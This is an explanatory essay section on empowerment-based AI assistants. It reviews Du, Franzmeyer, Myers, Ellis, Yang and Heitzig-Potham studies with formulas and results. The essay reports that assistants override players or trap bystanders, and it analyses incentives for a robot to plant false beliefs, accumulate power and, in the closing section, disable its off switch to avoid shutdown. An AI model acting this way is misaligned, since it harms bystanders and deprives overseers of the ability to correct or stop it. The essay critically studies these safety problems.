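People also give up options deliberately. A tourist may board a submarine, and a protester may have friends tie them to a tree. Someone may want to be unable to do great damage with a typing error, and someone who distrusts themselves with power may want others to hold it. The hardest case is a person who wants to die, since death reduces empowerment to zero.

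Cannell counts it as a success that his system would prevent suicide. He imagines a contented man whose brain develops a tumour that makes him suicidal, and argues that the man, before the tumour, would have wanted someone to intervene. The example is persuasive when illness has produced the wish to die and treatment could remove it, but less so for a considered decision near the end of life. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia.

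Someone must also choose the horizon and decide which future being counts as the same person. Cannell expects a capable system to favour "uploading", in which people's minds would run on computers. Anyone who does not regard an upload as the same person would see uploading as the loss of everyone the system was meant to serve. Cannell also thinks that a system built to empower a few particular people might try to end human reproduction. The defender who commented under *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* also lists people's concern for others and the combining of many agents as unsolved problems. He suggests empowering anything that appears to be an agent, in proportion to the evidence that it is one.

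### Assistants that leave people choices

Researchers have tried the idea with assistants much simpler than the systems Cannell has in mind. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues introduced Assistance via Empowerment, which estimates a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states spread. They tested it as a co-pilot in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The co-pilot's objective combined the game's reward with the player's empowerment. It steadied the craft and helped players land when empowerment had a suitable weight, but when the weight was too high it overrode the player and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

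Cannell attributes the hovering to the game's short horizon. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve more options than staying in the air. This is probably true, but the designer would then have to choose a horizon long enough to include those years and short enough that the system would still allow ordinary activities such as eating dinner.

Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced empowerment with a simpler measure, the number of states another agent can reach. In a small grid, their assistant opened a door for the other agent. If it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep the agent out of a place with few options. In a game of tag, assistants trained on this kind of objective protected their partner better than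 assistants trained directly to protect it.

In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues switched to effective empowerment, which they estimated by contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish futures that followed an action from those that did not. The method avoids long simulations and does not require the assistant to infer a person's reward function, but like earlier methods, it was applied only to grids and simple games.

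Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the predictable part and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

Their method, called Empower, starts with finished programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the rest of the text is, given what comes before the cut. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

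$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $i$ is the length of the continuation in tokens (words or pieces of words), $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's estimate of the continuation's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first three have a combined probability of 85%, but all four have only 51%, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

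The link to empowerment is that the information a programmer's next token carries about the future cannot exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable text therefore gives programmers little influence, and they lose little by leaving it to the assistant. Unpredictable text does not always give them much influence, since random typing is unpredictable too. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough, and the assistant never calculates how much control the programmer will have later.

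They trained the assistants on 4,138 programming questions, each with one attempted answer by Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google language model. The same model then played the programmer on 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. This simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with a version trained on continuations chosen without the threshold.

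Eighteen people also compared an Empower assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

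People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the untrained assistant, so Empower helped by making fewer bad suggestions rather than more good ones. The evidence that Empower helps anyone solve more problems comes from the simulated programmer. Ellis and colleagues also used a much looser threshold of 4 for the human study, which allows continuations with probabilities as low as about 6%.

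The study is good evidence for a modest kind of assistant, but it is weak evidence about Cannell's proposal, because Empower learns to imitate selected pieces of text and does not search for plans that increase anyone's power. Ellis and colleagues warn that a system trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeker, but they think their focus on empowering the user avoids this risk.

### When helping one person harms another

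A personal assistant can affect people it does not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The rest of the team loses flexibility, even though the assistant does not aim to harm them.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal and then receive a new one. The assistant moves boxes and learns to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps. A comparison assistant instead infers the user's current goal and helps them reach it. Neither objective includes the bystander.

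An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and counted how often this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
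| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The formal definition counts a loss of any size. If an assistant's side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to harm them, about half the layouts would show a loss, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret. The difference in rates between the two objectives is more informative. It is small for the weaker assistants but large for those that can move any box, and for these empowerment is the safer choice.

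Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop it. The empowerment maximiser models the bystander as moving at random and plans around them, so freezing them helps it less. The random assistant in that condition can also freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard for comparison and makes the 96% figure more striking and the 27% figure less reassuring.

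The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways, although none had an objective that opposed the bystander. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user did not need that corner.

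Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose the assistant takes more actions that help the user and harm the bystander than a random assistant would, and these extra actions reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 bits in total. The bystander then loses empowerment overall unless the assistant's other effects restore at least 2 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why two assistants in the same layout can have different effects.

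The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before reaching their goal. The original empowerment maximiser disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

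The researchers weighted both people equally but acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the weights. The assistant must also know what actions every bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

### Measuring power by the goals people could reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) addresses the problem of serving many people at once. It also replaces empowerment with a measure based on what people could achieve deliberately. The robot has a world model but no beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

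The robot begins with a wide range of possible goals, each a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal $g$, it estimates $V_h(s,g)$, the probability that person $h$ would reach the goal from state $s$ if they wanted to. It assumes that people act partly from habit, make mistakes and have fixed expectations about one another. A box with a secret code would therefore give a person little power if the robot's model included the fact that they don't know the code.

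The person's power in bits is then

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 to favour reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results gives $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, or 0 bits, although its ordinary empowerment is 1 bit. Power can even be negative. Someone who reaches each of a million goals with a probability of one in a million, whatever they do, has about −20 bits.

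To combine people, the robot calculates

$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

When $\xi$ and $\eta$ are both 1, a person with 1 bit contributes −0.5 to the score, and a person with 3 bits contributes −0.125. Giving two people 3 bits each therefore scores −0.25, while giving one of them 5 bits and the other 1 bit scores −0.53. The robot prefers the equal split, even though the total number of bits is the same.

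This formula also protects a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is −1. If one person loses their bit, their contribution falls to −1. The other person's contribution stays below zero however powerful they become, so no gain of theirs can bring the sum back up to −1.

The exponent $\eta$ is slightly above 1, which discourages the robot from sacrificing everyone's power now for more power later. The robot tries to increase the expected discounted sum of the resulting scores over time.

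The robot maximises the total "softly", meaning it usually but not always picks the better action. The probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $(-Q(s,a))^{-\beta}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total after that action and is always negative. With $\beta$ at 5, the robot chooses an action worth −1 over one worth −2 in 97% of cases, and over one worth −1.1 in 62%.

Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for soft choice. It makes the robot explore a little, which can improve its world model, and optimise less strongly for a measure that inevitably omits some aspects of power. Fully maximising that measure might drive the omitted aspects to terrible values. Soft choice reduces this risk but does not remove it. The robot will still almost always choose a harmful plan that scores far better than every alternative, and it will sometimes choose a harmful action by chance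 if that action scores only a little worse than a good one.

### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the robot's incentives in a series of small situations. The robot would label its buttons and promise to respond to commands in fixed ways, because people can achieve more when they can predict what it will do. It would also follow social norms that generally help people reach their goals.

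An ordinary empowerment maximiser would offer people as many options as possible, but this robot limits the menu to suit their ability to choose. If $\beta_h$ measures how reliably a person picks what they want, the best number of options is about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

When $\zeta$ is 2, a person who picks the right one of two options 88% of the time should get about six, and someone who does so 95% of the time should get about 19.

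The robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, because asking gives the person a chance to correct a mistake and keeps the choice open for longer. In one simple case, where the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the robot asks twice and then obeys. It eventually obeys because if it never did, the person would never have had the choice.

Some of the robot's incentives are less welcome. It might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to cooperate less. It might do research that only it can understand and so become more powerful than the people it serves. It would hand over something dangerous only to a person it considered unlikely to misuse it, so access would depend heavily on the robot's opinion of that person.

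The only learning experiment is small. A person in a grid could not open a locked door, and the robot did not know that their goal was on the other side. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce a useful sequence of actions without anyone specifying the goal. The experiment does not test the formula for sharing power, because there was only one person in the grid.

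Heitzig and Potham think that softly maximising a suitable measure of human power *might* be safer than maximising a utility function directly, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail. Training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model, for instance one that exaggerates how rational people are, and the robot would then believe that it had empowered them. In a large population, it would also need a rule for who counts as human. They list "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the robot's expected behaviours, but the definition covers only power as the robot measures it.

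### Would it let people switch it off?

A system that empowers people still has an instrumental reason to preserve itself, because it can't help them if it no longer exists. Salge and Polani included self-preservation among their aims from the start. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot with a pause button and a destroy button generally enables only the pause button. It also enables the destroy button if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. If the robot considers itself very helpful, it may disable even the pause button.

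A small calculation with ordinary empowerment shows why. Suppose a person has 3 bits per step with the robot's help and 2 bits without it, and the robot discounts the future by a factor of 0.9. If it disables its off switch, the person's total is $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ bits. A working switch gives the person a ninth outcome to choose from in addition to their eight, which raises 3 bits to 3.17. After this step, there is a single chance $q$ that the person will use it to shut the robot down permanently. The total for leaving the switch alone is

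$$3.17 + 0.9\,\big[(1-q) \times 31.7 + q \times 20\big] = 31.7 - 10.5q$$

The robot therefore disables the switch unless $q$ is below about 16%, so people keep it only when they are unlikely to want it.

Unlike a robot that maximises its own empowerment, this one can prefer permanent shutdown to staying on. It would do so if the person would have 3 bits of empowerment without it and only 2 with it. But it relies on its own estimate of how useful it is. Its operators may want to shut it down because they believe that estimate is wrong, and a robot that overestimates its usefulness would resist them. A more capable robot may also be more useful, which gives it a stronger reason to stay on even when its estimate is accurate.

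Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start minimising human power. This is meant to make people less dependent on the robot and protect them if it fails. The same assumption should make a working off switch more valuable, since people would need one if the robot malfunctioned. How much more valuable depends on the probability the designers choose and on how much harm the robot expects a faulty version of itself to do before anyone could reach the switch.
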